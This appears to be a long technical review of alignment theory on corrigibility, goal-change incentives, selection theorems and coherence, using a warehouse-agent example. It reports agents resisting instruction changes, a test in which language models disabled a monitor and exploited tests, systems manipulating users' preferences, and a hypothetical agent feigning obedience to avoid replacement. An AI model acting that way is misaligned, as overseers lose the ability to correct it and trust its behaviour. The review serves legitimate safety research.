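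Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the idea to a planned change of job. A robot at a concert first gives wristbands to guests it judges to be adults and later serves drinks to guests with wristbands. It loses a point if it asks for identification or if a random human check finds a mistake, and it gains a point for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband. With only the first job, it would give wristbands to guests who looked old enough, and with only the second, it would serve only guests with wristbands. But a robot that maximises its total points across both jobs gives everyone a wristband, because this earns 0.99 points per guest instead of about 0.5.

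Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to give the robot a corrective reward when its job changes. The reward equals what the robot could have expected from continuing the old job minus what it expects from the new one. They prove that the robot then does the first job as if the second did not exist, and afterwards does the second as well as possible. The weakness is that a robot able to delete the corrective reward would neither gain nor lose by doing so. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new job, which should make this more stable.

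One could also try to rule out any trade between task success and control of the instruction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models an agent that can block or cause its own shutdown instruction, and treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, so a gain of 0.5 in task success could never justify interfering with the instruction. However, Soares and colleagues warn that an agent determined to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

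### Planning for the instruction in force

An agent can avoid comparing goals by planning only for the instruction it has now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine agents whose objective may change while they are running. If g_t is the goal in force at time t and s_t is the state of the world, the combined function scores each moment by the goal of that moment:

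Σ U_{g_t}(s_t)

An agent that plans at time k for its current goal scores the whole future by that goal instead:

Σ U_{g_k}(s_t), over all t > k

This agent gains nothing from being given an easier goal later, because achieving that goal adds no utility under its current one. Whether it resists a change depends on how it predicts its own future actions. A "TI-considering" agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) expects to pursue the new goal after a change, so it has a reason to preserve the current one. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it will always pursue the current goal, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a change.

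Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake when the agent walks past, and stepping on certain tiles changes the rewards directly. An agent that maximises the rewards it will actually receive makes both objects valuable and collects both. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor seeks out the tiles, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

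The foresighted warehouse agent, which took a damaged red crate because it expected a blue instruction at noon, was TI-considering. If it could turn off its radio, it might do that instead. It would have no reason to resist tomorrow's instruction if today's goal covered only today, but it would have one if it were instructed to hold the red crate on as many days as possible from now on. Resistance to a new instruction can therefore come from an instructed goal that extends past the time of that instruction, and does not by itself show that the agent has an unconditional utility function.

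A TI-ignoring agent is easier to redirect, but its indifference to goal changes depends on conditions that may not hold. If other parties can see its goal, it might change that goal to convince them that it will cooperate. It also has no reason to protect its instructions from accidents. Nor does it prepare for its next instruction, whereas an agent that anticipates several possible goals can keep its options open.

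Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs a goal that accepts changes even when the agent knows they are possible. The construction first gives the agent the ability to refuse any change of goal at no cost, so it has no reason to spend anything on preventing a request. It then replaces the original goal G with a new one that scores each action as follows:

R(s, a) = Q_G(s, a, refusing changes) + δ if the agent accepts changes

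Here δ is a small bonus and Q_G is the long-run value of the action under G, calculated as if the agent refused any change and kept pursuing G. The agent maximises only this immediate score, so all the long-term planning is in Q_G.

Suppose going straight to the red crate while refusing changes is worth 0.9, a detour to turn off the radio reduces this to 0.8, and the bonus δ for being willing to accept changes is 0.01. Going straight and accepting changes then scores 0.91, while taking the detour scores at most 0.81. The agent therefore goes straight to the crate and leaves the operator free to redirect it. It also has no reason to provoke a new instruction, because it gets the bonus whether or not one arrives.

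Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes sent through designated channels, and that the agent performs as well as it would under the original goal until the first request for a change. Both results require that the original goal place no value on its own preservation. The performance result also requires that an action have the same effects whichever goal the agent has. The construction still doesn't strictly discourage the agent from blocking changes when doing so wouldn't lower its utility, and the agent may do damage before anyone can intervene.

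Hudson also tested the idea on three language models with programming tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Models told they could disable a monitor did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. Models given the transformed goal still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, so the transformation made them accept oversight but did not improve the assigned goal.

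### What training rewards

Nobody has to write down the combined function for a system to learn behaviour that maximises it. What matters is whether the agent's actions affect its goals during training. Suppose each episode begins with a goal drawn at random, with probability p(g), whatever the agent does. The average return of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ p(g) · E[U_g | π, g], over all goals g

Since p(g) is the same for every policy, the return contains no term for influencing the goal. The best policy is the one that does best under each goal separately.

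Many researchers train goal-conditioned policies this way. In *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025), for example, the training procedure samples a goal uniformly from a set and keeps it for the whole episode. Such training neither rewards an agent for trying to get easier goals nor penalises it for preferring them, because the agent never has an opportunity to act on that preference.

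Now suppose the agent's behavior can change the instruction during the task. The fixed p(g) becomes P(g | π), and the agent can raise its return by shifting this distribution. For example, suppose the warehouse agent starts each episode by reporting on the stock. A discouraging report about the blue crate raises the chance of a red instruction from 50% to 90%, which increases expected success by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Making the report takes time, which lowers expected success by 0.1. The net gain is 0.1, so training will reinforce discouraging reports.

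Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same incentive where the changing goals are a person's preferences. In one example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at 100. If the system is scored at each step by Bob's preferences at the time, exposing him is optimal whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If a higher long-run average reward is available after the change than the best available without it, influencing the person is always optimal over a long enough period.

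Scoring everything by the initial preferences isn't a reliable remedy. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one. Shorter planning horizons can rule out some slow forms of manipulation, but they also leave out long-term harms. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes users trust the system less and lowers later rewards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

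Some training methods choose each episode's goal based on the agent's past performance, so the goal depends on earlier behaviour even though it stays fixed within the episode. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) describes methods that select goals of intermediate difficulty or goals that most improve the policy. Similar methods could apply to language models, since *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) points out that each question in a training set can count as a goal. Under some of these schemes, an agent could get easier goals later by failing at hard ones now. Training that maximises only the current episode's return does not reward this strategy.

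The learning algorithm can undo that protection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learning systems would change their own future inputs to improve their performance. Adding meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how a system learns, could reveal an incentive to do so. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also failed some of the tests. Both passed with a mitigation. Designers who want to remove the incentive to influence goals therefore need to check whether any part of the learning process rewards results across episodes, even if the goal stays fixed within each episode.

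## What success on many goals requires of an agent

The axioms and the money pumps both start from an agent's preferences. We can also start from its performance and ask what a goal-conditioned policy must contain to succeed nearly as often as possible at a wide range of instructed goals. If it had to contain a utility function of its own, the disputes over completeness and resolute choice would matter much less, because training a capable enough agent would also produce that utility function.

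### Asking what performance selects for

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth), who later co-wrote the toy coherence theorem, proposed a research programme to answer such questions with selection theorems, for agents produced by natural selection, machine learning or economic competition. The programme describes an agent by its "type signature", which covers the agent's parts (such as goals or a model of the world), what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. Each theorem assumes part of this signature and derives more of it.

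Wentworth counts coherence theorems as one example. On his reading, they show that any agent that does not behave as an expected-utility maximiser has a better strategy available, so a process that weeds out dominated strategies should leave only maximisers. But he also thinks that the theorems' assumptions fit real agents badly. He cites one result for agents with internal state, where the conclusion that still holds is Pareto optimality over several utility functions. This means that no other strategy does better on one function without doing worse on another. An agent that never weighs U_red against U_blue could meet that standard.

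Readers discussing *Selection Theorems* raise other reservations. Coherence arguments need a further assumption, and Rohin Shah gives the example of a resource that the agent does not value for its own sake. DragonGod says the theorems assume that preferences stay the same over time, do not depend on how the agent reached its position, and are complete. A policy that ranks crates by the current instruction violates the first assumption, unless the instruction counts as part of the outcome. Thomas Kwa concludes that any argument from coherence should end in a claim about selection.

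### Competence at goals of a given depth

Richens and colleagues proved the selection theorem that bears most directly on goal-conditioned policies. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and no reward function. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

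The simplest goal is to reach one of a given set of states, or state-action pairs, now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal consists of several subgoals to be reached in order. A goal can also offer alternatives, any one of which is enough. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest alternative. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a fixed sequence of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to work and how likely the robot is to find an engineer.

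A failure rate, δ, measures competence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best that any policy could achieve. If the best possible policy fetches the blue crate from its high shelf 40% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.05 must fetch it at least 38% of the time. (Regret is the shortfall from the best possible performance, so this condition is a bound on regret.)

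### Reading probabilities from either-or goals

Suppose a grasp at the blue crate succeeds with probability 0.4, and we can estimate that probability only by giving the agent goals and watching its choices. We give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a green button and then succeed in at most k of ten grasps, or press a yellow button and then succeed in more than k of them. Its first action commits it to one alternative, so we need to observe only that action. To have the best chance of meeting the goal, the agent should press the button for the likelier alternative.

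| k | Chance of at most k successes (green) | Chance of more than k successes (yellow) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

We raise k one step at a time and note when the agent switches from yellow to green. An optimal agent switches at k = 4, and 4 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.4. By repeating this for every state, action and result, we can estimate all the environment's transition probabilities, which make up a complete world model, without examining the agent's internals.

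A less competent agent can switch in the wrong place, but δ limits how far off it can be. If δ = 0.05, the alternative it chooses must be at least 95% as likely as the better one, so it must still switch at k = 4. If δ = 0.5, the chosen alternative only has to be half as likely. The agent may then press either button at k = 3 and at k = 4, and our estimate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

Each grasp adds two subgoals (getting into position and acting, then obtaining the right result) and the button adds one, so ten grasps make a goal of depth 21. In general, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

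|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the denominator is 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, so the error is at most √0.0105, or about 0.10. Increasing the depth n to 201 would halve this bound.

Depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 need only succeed a tenth as often as the best policy, yet at depth 476 it has the same error bound of 0.10. For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as depth grows. However, it is not very informative about rare events. If P = 0.001, the bound at n = 51 and δ = 0.05 is about 0.0065, more than six times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

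The theorem assumes competence at every goal of depth n or less, but the proof uses only a small family of either-or goals like the ones above. Success at those goals is therefore enough to show that a policy contains the information needed to simulate its environment. As Richens and colleagues note, this doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan.

### No axioms, and a goal that comes from outside

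Richens and colleagues do not require the agent to obey axioms of rationality, which they say current agents violate. Their condition tolerates incoherent choices. In the grasping example with δ = 0.5, the agent may press green at k = 3 and yellow at k = 4. Pressing green at k = 3 makes sense only if "at most three successes" has a probability of at least one half, and pressing yellow at k = 4 makes sense only if "more than four" does. Both can be true only if exactly four successes is impossible. No estimate of the grasp's success rate strictly between 0 and 1 would justify both choices, but the agent stays within its allowed failure rate.

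This freedom disappears as δ falls to zero. An agent that always maximises its probability of success has a goal-relative utility function that assigns 1 to success at the given goal and 0 to failure. This follows from competence alone. Success at many goals therefore pushes a policy towards choices that make sense as the pursuit of each goal.

Whether it also pushes the policy towards a goal of its own is a separate question, because the proof takes the goals as given. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Their procedure derives the model from a policy and its goals. If we did not know that the agent was trying to meet the either-or goal, we could infer nothing about grasps from its pressing the green button, because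 it might just prefer green.

Representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, derive both a utility function and a set of beliefs from an agent's preferences. But Richens and colleagues observe that we might be able to fit a utility function and a world model even to a policy that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their own theorem takes the agent's goals as given and recovers the true environment. A variant, which also takes the goals as given, recovers the agent's beliefs instead, if we assume that the agent performs nearly as well as possible according to its own model.

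### Immediate goals and an experiment

Success on a wide range of goals requires a world model when the goals take several steps, but not when they all concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must meet immediately after its first action, even though its policy puts no limit on any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best for each set of results. For example, if every lever on a control panel does the same thing, pulling the first one is always optimal, whatever that thing is, so seeing the agent pull it tells us nothing about what the levers do.

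They also tried the recovery procedure on trained agents, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible results in each state. The agents learned from a record of random behaviour, between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. The researchers then gave them either-or goals of increasing depth and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The average errors included these:

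| Maximum goal depth | Agents trained on 500 steps | Agents trained on 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

More training helped at every goal depth. Deeper goals made little difference for the agents trained for 500 steps, presumably because the procedure had already recovered the agents' inaccurate model of the environment and could not improve on it.

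At every length of training and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovery procedure still worked, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth up to which an agent kept its average regret to 4%. This is encouraging for applying the idea to real systems, which will usually fail at some goals. But these agents were built with an explicit world model and used it to plan, so the experiment tests only the recovery procedure, and the claim about agents trained without a model still rests on the proof.

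### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem covers only agents that never randomise and always see the full state of the world. Cifuentes removes both restrictions. For agents that randomise, the result holds only when δ is below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choice gives no information about which alternative is likelier.

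Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. We could ask the agent for either r successes in a row or s failures in a row. If grasps succeed 40% of the time, five successes in a row (0.0102) are likelier than ten failures in a row (0.0060), but six successes (0.0041) are less likely. We could infer from an optimal agent's choices that the success rate is between 0.38 and 0.41. With such goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n, but the agent must correctly compare events that almost never happen.

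The result holds when states are hidden, even if they all look the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts, and it needs knowledge only for its first decision. The goals still refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. If they referred to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent in a world where every state looks the same would need no knowledge of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

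### Average performance and memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the demand for competence at every goal with a demand for low regret on average. The argument turns each either-or goal into a bet. Suppose one side of the bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. An agent that picks the wrong side 10% of the time wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is 7.5% less than the best possible 0.8. In general, if the better side wins with probability ½ + m and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, its regret is

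δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

Low regret therefore requires w to be small unless m is close to zero. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, even an agent that is always wrong loses only 4%.

From this, Nayebi derives a bound on the average error of the recovered probabilities. Let N be the number of attempts in each goal and δ̄ the average regret, and count a bet as clear if its margin m is at least γ. Apart from a term of order 1/N, the average error is at most

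√( (1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ) ) / √N + δ̄ · (1 + 2γ) / 4γ

With γ = 1/4, 400 attempts and an average regret of 2%, this comes to 0.087 + 0.03, or about 0.12. The 0.03 does not shrink as the goals get longer. An agent with low average regret may still do very badly on a few transitions, and longer goals of the same kind will not fix that.

When the agent sees only part of the world, low regret also requires memory. Suppose the operator gives the day's instruction in the morning, and by noon the agent sees only the loading dock, which looks the same on red and blue days. We ask the agent to bet on whether the operator will accept a red crate. The operator accepts it with probability 0.9 on red days and 0.1 on blue days. An agent whose memory state is the same on both kinds of day must use the same betting probabilities on both. If red and blue days are equally common, its average regret on this bet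 is at least 44%. Nayebi's theorem implies that any agent with lower regret must have different memory states on red and blue days.

### Why tracking the instruction is not a preference

The same theorem applies to mixtures of tasks. Suppose an evaluation first draws a hidden regime, such as "red day" or "blue day", and then a bet. If two regimes can look the same at the moment of choice but call for opposite bets with some confidence, a low-regret agent must have an internal variable that differs between them. Nayebi argues that competence under shifting tasks therefore favours persistent variables that affect behaviour across many tasks. Nayebi compares the function of these variables to that of moods and bodily drives, but makes no claim about experience.

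In the warehouse, the persistent variable that affects everything the agent does records which instruction is in force. It selects a row of the crate table and is useful only because it changes with the instruction, so it differs from an unconditional utility function. It also doesn't rank the rows. The evaluation draws the regime, the agent can't influence the draw, and the theorem doesn't cover choices between a red day and a blue one.

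The comparison with moods can mislead, because fear involves both registering danger and wanting to escape it. The theorem requires only the registering. An agent could know that today is a blue day without wishing it were red. It could also have that wish, but its low regret on the bets would not be evidence of it.

### Spoken instructions and single rewards

Nayebi cites two further extensions that change the goals. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study robots that act on intentions expressed in language, such as "pick up the red block". They prove that an agent able to achieve a set of these intentions must have a partial world model, which covers the states and actions relevant to those intentions and may leave out the rest.

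Many of the intentions in their framework are "task-agnostic". For example, a robot can pick up an unobstructed red block whether its job is to build a tower, clear the table or sort by colour. This skill stays the same across instructions without being a goal of the robot's own, because it is useful for all three jobs and implies no preference among them.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, instead consider an agent with one fixed reward in an environment with n states and m actions. If we start with no idea of the transition probabilities, learning which policy is optimal gives us exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. An agent that picks one action for each state has mⁿ possible policies. Relabelling the actions turns an environment that favours one policy into one that favours another,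 so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ.

For 20 states and 5 actions, this gives about 46 bits to describe an environment with 1,900 independent probabilities. A single goal requires far less knowledge than the flexible competence that Richens and colleagues assume. The number of bits is also the same for every reward function that varies across states. Harwood and colleagues assume that the agent has a lasting goal, and the amount of information they find in its policy does not indicate what that goal is.

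### Two policies that pass the same tests

To check whether success on many goals implies an unconditional utility function, suppose a developer tests two warehouse policies on a large set of goals. The policies choose the same actions for every tested goal and every history, but the tests happen to leave out the instruction "do as you like until five". Given that instruction, the first policy, which we will call the plain policy, stands still. The second, the collector, fetches the blue crate, even at some trouble and expense.

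Because the two policies act identically on every tested goal, they succeed at each one equally often. If one has a failure rate of at most δ, so does the other. The recovery procedure queries the policies only on tested goals, so it returns the same world model for both. Anything that follows from the test results is therefore true of both policies. But only the collector prefers holding the blue crate when nobody has asked for it, so the test results can neither imply such a preference nor rule it out.

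Testing the missing instruction would not change much, since every possible behaviour satisfies "do as you like" and both policies would pass. The collector could also act on its preference during ordinary tasks. Most of the goals in these theorems have no deadline, so it could carry the blue crate around for an hour, put it down, and then fetch the red one as instructed, with no effect on its success rate. If δ is above zero, it could even pursue blue crates in ways that lower its success rate slightly. For example, when the best possible rate is 0.9 and δ = 0.05, a rate of 0.855 is good enough.

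The tests do exclude some preferences. An agent that fetched the blue crate whenever its operator asked for the red one would fail half of its tasks. Any preference that the tests don't exclude must either give way to the instruction, as the collector's does, or give the agent a reason to obey. The warehouse agent, for example, wants as many days as possible with the blue crate and obeys to avoid being replaced. It could pass every test in which it expects disobedience to lead to replacement, and its preference might show only when it no longer expects this.

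Each test a developer adds may catch another collector, but as long as some combination of history and goal remains untested, we can describe a policy that differs from the plain one only there. Two of Nayebi's own results have this form. In the first, a hidden variable has a particular value with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. The better side of every even-odds bet is the same in both environments, so we cannot infer from an agent's perfect record on those bets which environment it is in. (Bets against lotteries with known odds can distinguish them.) In the second, a hidden coin toss determines the next state either alone or in combination with the agent's action. Under both accounts, each action has a 50% chance of each result. The accounts differ only in what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, and no experiment on the transition probabilities can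 settle that.

Nayebi also proves that if two agents have minimal memories and their regret approaches zero on the same tests, their memories must be equivalent, differing only in how they label their contents. A memory is minimal if it contains no distinctions beyond those the tests require. The theorem may not rule out the collector's extra preference, because remembering whether it is working or off duty could make the collector's memory non-minimal without making it do worse on the tests. The equivalence also covers only the histories that the tests include.

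The collector could still be harmful. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with an accurate world model can, in principle, work out a good policy for any well-defined objective. The knowledge that lets an agent fetch red crates reliably would also help it fetch blue ones for itself. Success on many goals therefore shows that a policy contains the knowledge needed to pursue a lasting aim effectively, if it has one.

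### How the two kinds of theorem differ

The VNM theorem has little in common with the selection theorems in either its conditions or its conclusions. They are easy to confuse because in each, conditions on an agent's behaviour imply something about its structure.

| | VNM theorem | Selection theorems for goal-conditioned policies |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Complete, transitive preferences that satisfy continuity and independence | Success close to the best possible on a specified set of goals |
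| What it takes as input | The agent's ranking of all lotteries over a chosen set of outcomes | The agent's policy and the goals it receives |
| What it delivers | A utility function over those outcomes, unique except for its zero point and unit | Approximate transition probabilities, or distinctions that the agent's memory must draw |
| What it implies about an unconditional utility function | One exists if a single ranking of outcomes satisfies the axioms whatever the instruction | Nothing, since agents with and without one can succeed equally often |

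Combining the two does not yield an unconditional utility function, because the VNM theorem would need a single ranking for all instructions, and success at separate goals provides only a ranking under each goal. The plain policy and the collector differ in whether they have that single ranking. To say which one a developer is more likely to get, we would need to know how training produces policies as well as how well they perform.

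## What training makes coherent

The plain policy and the collector pass the same tests, so a developer has to look at how training works to predict which one it will produce. Training pressure toward coherence could make the warehouse agent better at getting the red crate on red days and the blue crate on blue days, or it could give the agent a single aim that explains its behavior on both.

### A force toward goal-directedness

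*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that incoherent agents face pressure to change, and that the change usually makes them more goal-directed. A goal-directed agent behaves similarly across situations and gathers resources, unlike a creature that only twitches. The essay responds to Shah's observation that every policy maximises some utility function. If so, coherence rules out no behaviour, but it could still make some behaviour more likely, which is enough for a probabilistic prediction about advanced AI.

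Pressure towards coherence could act in three ways. An agent might revise its own preferences, its designers or a selection process might favour coherence, or coherent agents might outcompete others. Grace concentrates on the first and gives the example of an assistant that buys its user a $5-a-week gym membership. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend.

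If the assistant prefers better memberships and more money, but the strength of these preferences varies from one comparison to the next, then it is giving away money it wants to keep and has a reason to change. This is true even though an observer could interpret its behaviour as coherent by supposing that it likes agreeing to offers.

This assumes that an agent has preferences distinct from its behaviour. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second couple to drive off once they agree.

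Grace also expects an agent that becomes more coherent to keep preferences similar to its old ones. An agent that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a fixed price, such as twelve, and is much less likely to develop a taste for one elaborate sequence of trades. The fixed price wastes less, so the agent gets more of what it wanted before. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans similarly wastes effort starting and abandoning projects.

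Grace mentions in passing an example that is closer to an instructed agent. The agent in it values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. It is not incoherent, so it faces no obvious internal pressure to change. The warehouse agent's preferences depend on the instruction in the same way that this agent's depend on the day, so it has no obvious reason to change either.

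The owner of an agent whose preferences depend on the day may still have a reason to reform it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have got the ball for $2 less. You have reason to complain because the AI's preferences depend on the day and yours do not. An operator who wants different crates on different days has no such complaint about an agent whose preferences follow the instructions, except where the costs of switching outweigh the benefits.

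Grace does not claim that the pressure is strong. Humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although engineers have often built in decades what evolution took far longer to produce.

### Which way to reform

A genuinely incoherent agent may have no reason, by its own standards, to become coherent, as Grace acknowledges in a footnote. This weakens the idea that agents will reform themselves. Suppose the warehouse agent is indifferent between a red crate and one coin in some choices, and between a red crate and two coins in others. It will sell the crate for one coin and buy it back for two. If it started with the crate and 10 coins, it now has the crate and 9. We would call this a loss, but the agent was indifferent at each step, so by the standard of those choices the two outcomes are equally good.

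The problem spreads to anything else the agent values in coins. If a battery is worth two coins, it is worth two crates by the first rate and one crate by the second. Similarly, in logic, every statement follows from a contradiction.

The agent may also prefer 10 coins to 9 when it compares them directly, but this preference conflicts with its others, and together they don't determine which one should change. The agent could restore consistency by valuing the crate at one coin, valuing it at two, or no longer caring about coins. Similarly, an agent's cyclic preferences don't determine which link of the cycle it should break. Grace guesses that such agents often want to reform in practice. This is plausible for people, but it is a guess about how the agents' minds work and doesn't follow from their preferences.

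Developers avoid this problem because they judge the agent by their own standard. A developer who wants cheap deliveries can count the missing coin as a loss whatever the agent's preferences imply. External pressure is therefore easier to justify than self-reform, but where it pushes the agent depends entirely on what that standard measures.

### Whether the goal has to be fixed

Pressure toward coherence would not obviously give an agent a goal that never changes. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this doubt about a common picture of advanced AI, in which an outermost loop with one fixed goal directs all the system's abilities. Humans became far more capable than other apes without such a loop. We reason and plan in many areas of life, take up and drop goals, and use our abilities for whichever goal is active. nostalgebraist asked why an AI could not be like this, and what would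 lead natural selection or gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, to add the loop.

Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, replied that goals may start out unstable and become stable because stable agents steer the future more effectively. On this view, an agent whose goals change over time is like several agents fighting over the same resources. Bensinger imagines a woman, Alice, who turns into a werewolf every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, so human Alice will try to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. The two might also agree to merge into a single agent that pursues a compromise, since both would prefer this to endlessly undoing each other's work.

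The argument works only if each Alice cares what happens while the other is in charge. If each of the warehouse agent's goals covers only the day on which the agent has that goal, the red-day and blue-day stages have nothing to bargain over.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, questioned the assumption that a learning system has a single goal. Training reinforces the computations that help in particular situations, so Pope expects a range of values whose influence depends strongly on the situation. New situations can add values. For example, someone with ordinary moral habits who has to choose a charity may find that "don't steal" and "be nice" give little guidance, and adopt utilitarianism. But utilitarianism also applies to matters the old habits already covered, and where they conflict, the person has to modify, restrict or give up utilitarianism.

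Pope thinks many learning systems will go through something like this, and that sufficiently rational parts would agree on a joint policy, so the whole system would act as if it had a utility function. Pope and Bensinger both allow for coherence across situations, but Pope describes it as a compromise among values that training has already reinforced. If training has mostly reinforced doing the current task as instructed, that value will strongly influence the compromise.

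### Learning to anticipate one's own actions

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show more exactly what training changes in a policy with one fixed goal. The paper calls a policy "incoherent" if its present choices don't account for how it will act later. This meaning is unrelated to violating the axioms of expected utility.

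Such policies arise when someone turns a predictive model into an agent. The model has learned how likely various actions are, perhaps from records of human behaviour. To make it pursue a goal, we condition it on success, so that it chooses each action with the probability that action would have if we already knew the attempt would succeed. A decision transformer works roughly this way.

Karwowski and Douglas illustrate the problem with a mountain race. The runner first chooses between a fast trail over a ridge and a slow trail through a forest, and each trail later forks. On the ridge, the upper branch leads to certain success and the lower one ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to the finish, but the runner arrives later and succeeds with probability 3/4. The predictive model gives each branch of a fork a probability of 1/2.

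Under this model, a runner on the ridge succeeds half the time and a runner in the forest succeeds three quarters of the time. Conditioning on success weights the first choice by these chances:

P(ridge) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 3/4) = 0.4

P(forest) = (3/4) / (1/2 + 3/4) = 0.6

But the policy is also conditioned on success at the second fork, where the lower branch never succeeds, so a runner who follows the policy always takes the upper branch and never falls. At the first fork, the policy favours the forest because of the danger of a fall that its own choice at the second fork prevents.

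To measure this mismatch, Karwowski and Douglas compare a policy π with one that responds to π's actual prospects:

π*(a | s) ∝ P(success | action a in state s, then following π)^(1/δ)

At a lower temperature δ, prospects affect choices more strongly, so the policy favours the best action more heavily. Incoherence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, averaged over the states that π visits and summed over the steps. This divergence is zero when the two probability distributions match.

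With δ = 1, a version of the softmax rule common in machine learning, the prospects of 1 on the ridge and 3/4 in the forest give the ridge a probability of 1 / (1 + 3/4) = 4/7. The incoherence of the conditioned policy is

0.4 · ln(0.4 / (4/7)) + 0.6 · ln(0.6 / (3/7)) ≈ 0.06

A policy that takes the ridge with probability 4/7, and chooses as before at the later forks, has no incoherence at this temperature.

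| Policy | Takes the ridge | Takes the forest | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Conditioned on success | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Coherent at δ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Optimal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Coherence in this sense does not guarantee good performance. The coherent policy in the table still takes the worse trail 43% of the time. A runner that would always fall into the chasm if it took the ridge, and so always chooses the forest, is also coherent. It correctly anticipates its own actions, and its behavior on the ridge does not affect the measure because it never goes there.

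Retraining a policy on its own attempts raises its probability of taking the ridge above 4/7. Suppose the conditioned policy runs the race many times and we condition on success again. Every attempt on the ridge now succeeds, compared with three quarters of those in the forest, so each new round multiplies the odds of taking the ridge by 4/3. The probability rises from 0.40 to 0.47, 0.54 and 0.61, and reaches about 0.90 after ten rounds of conditioning in all. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining lowers incoherence and improves the return, and that the policy converges to the optimal one.

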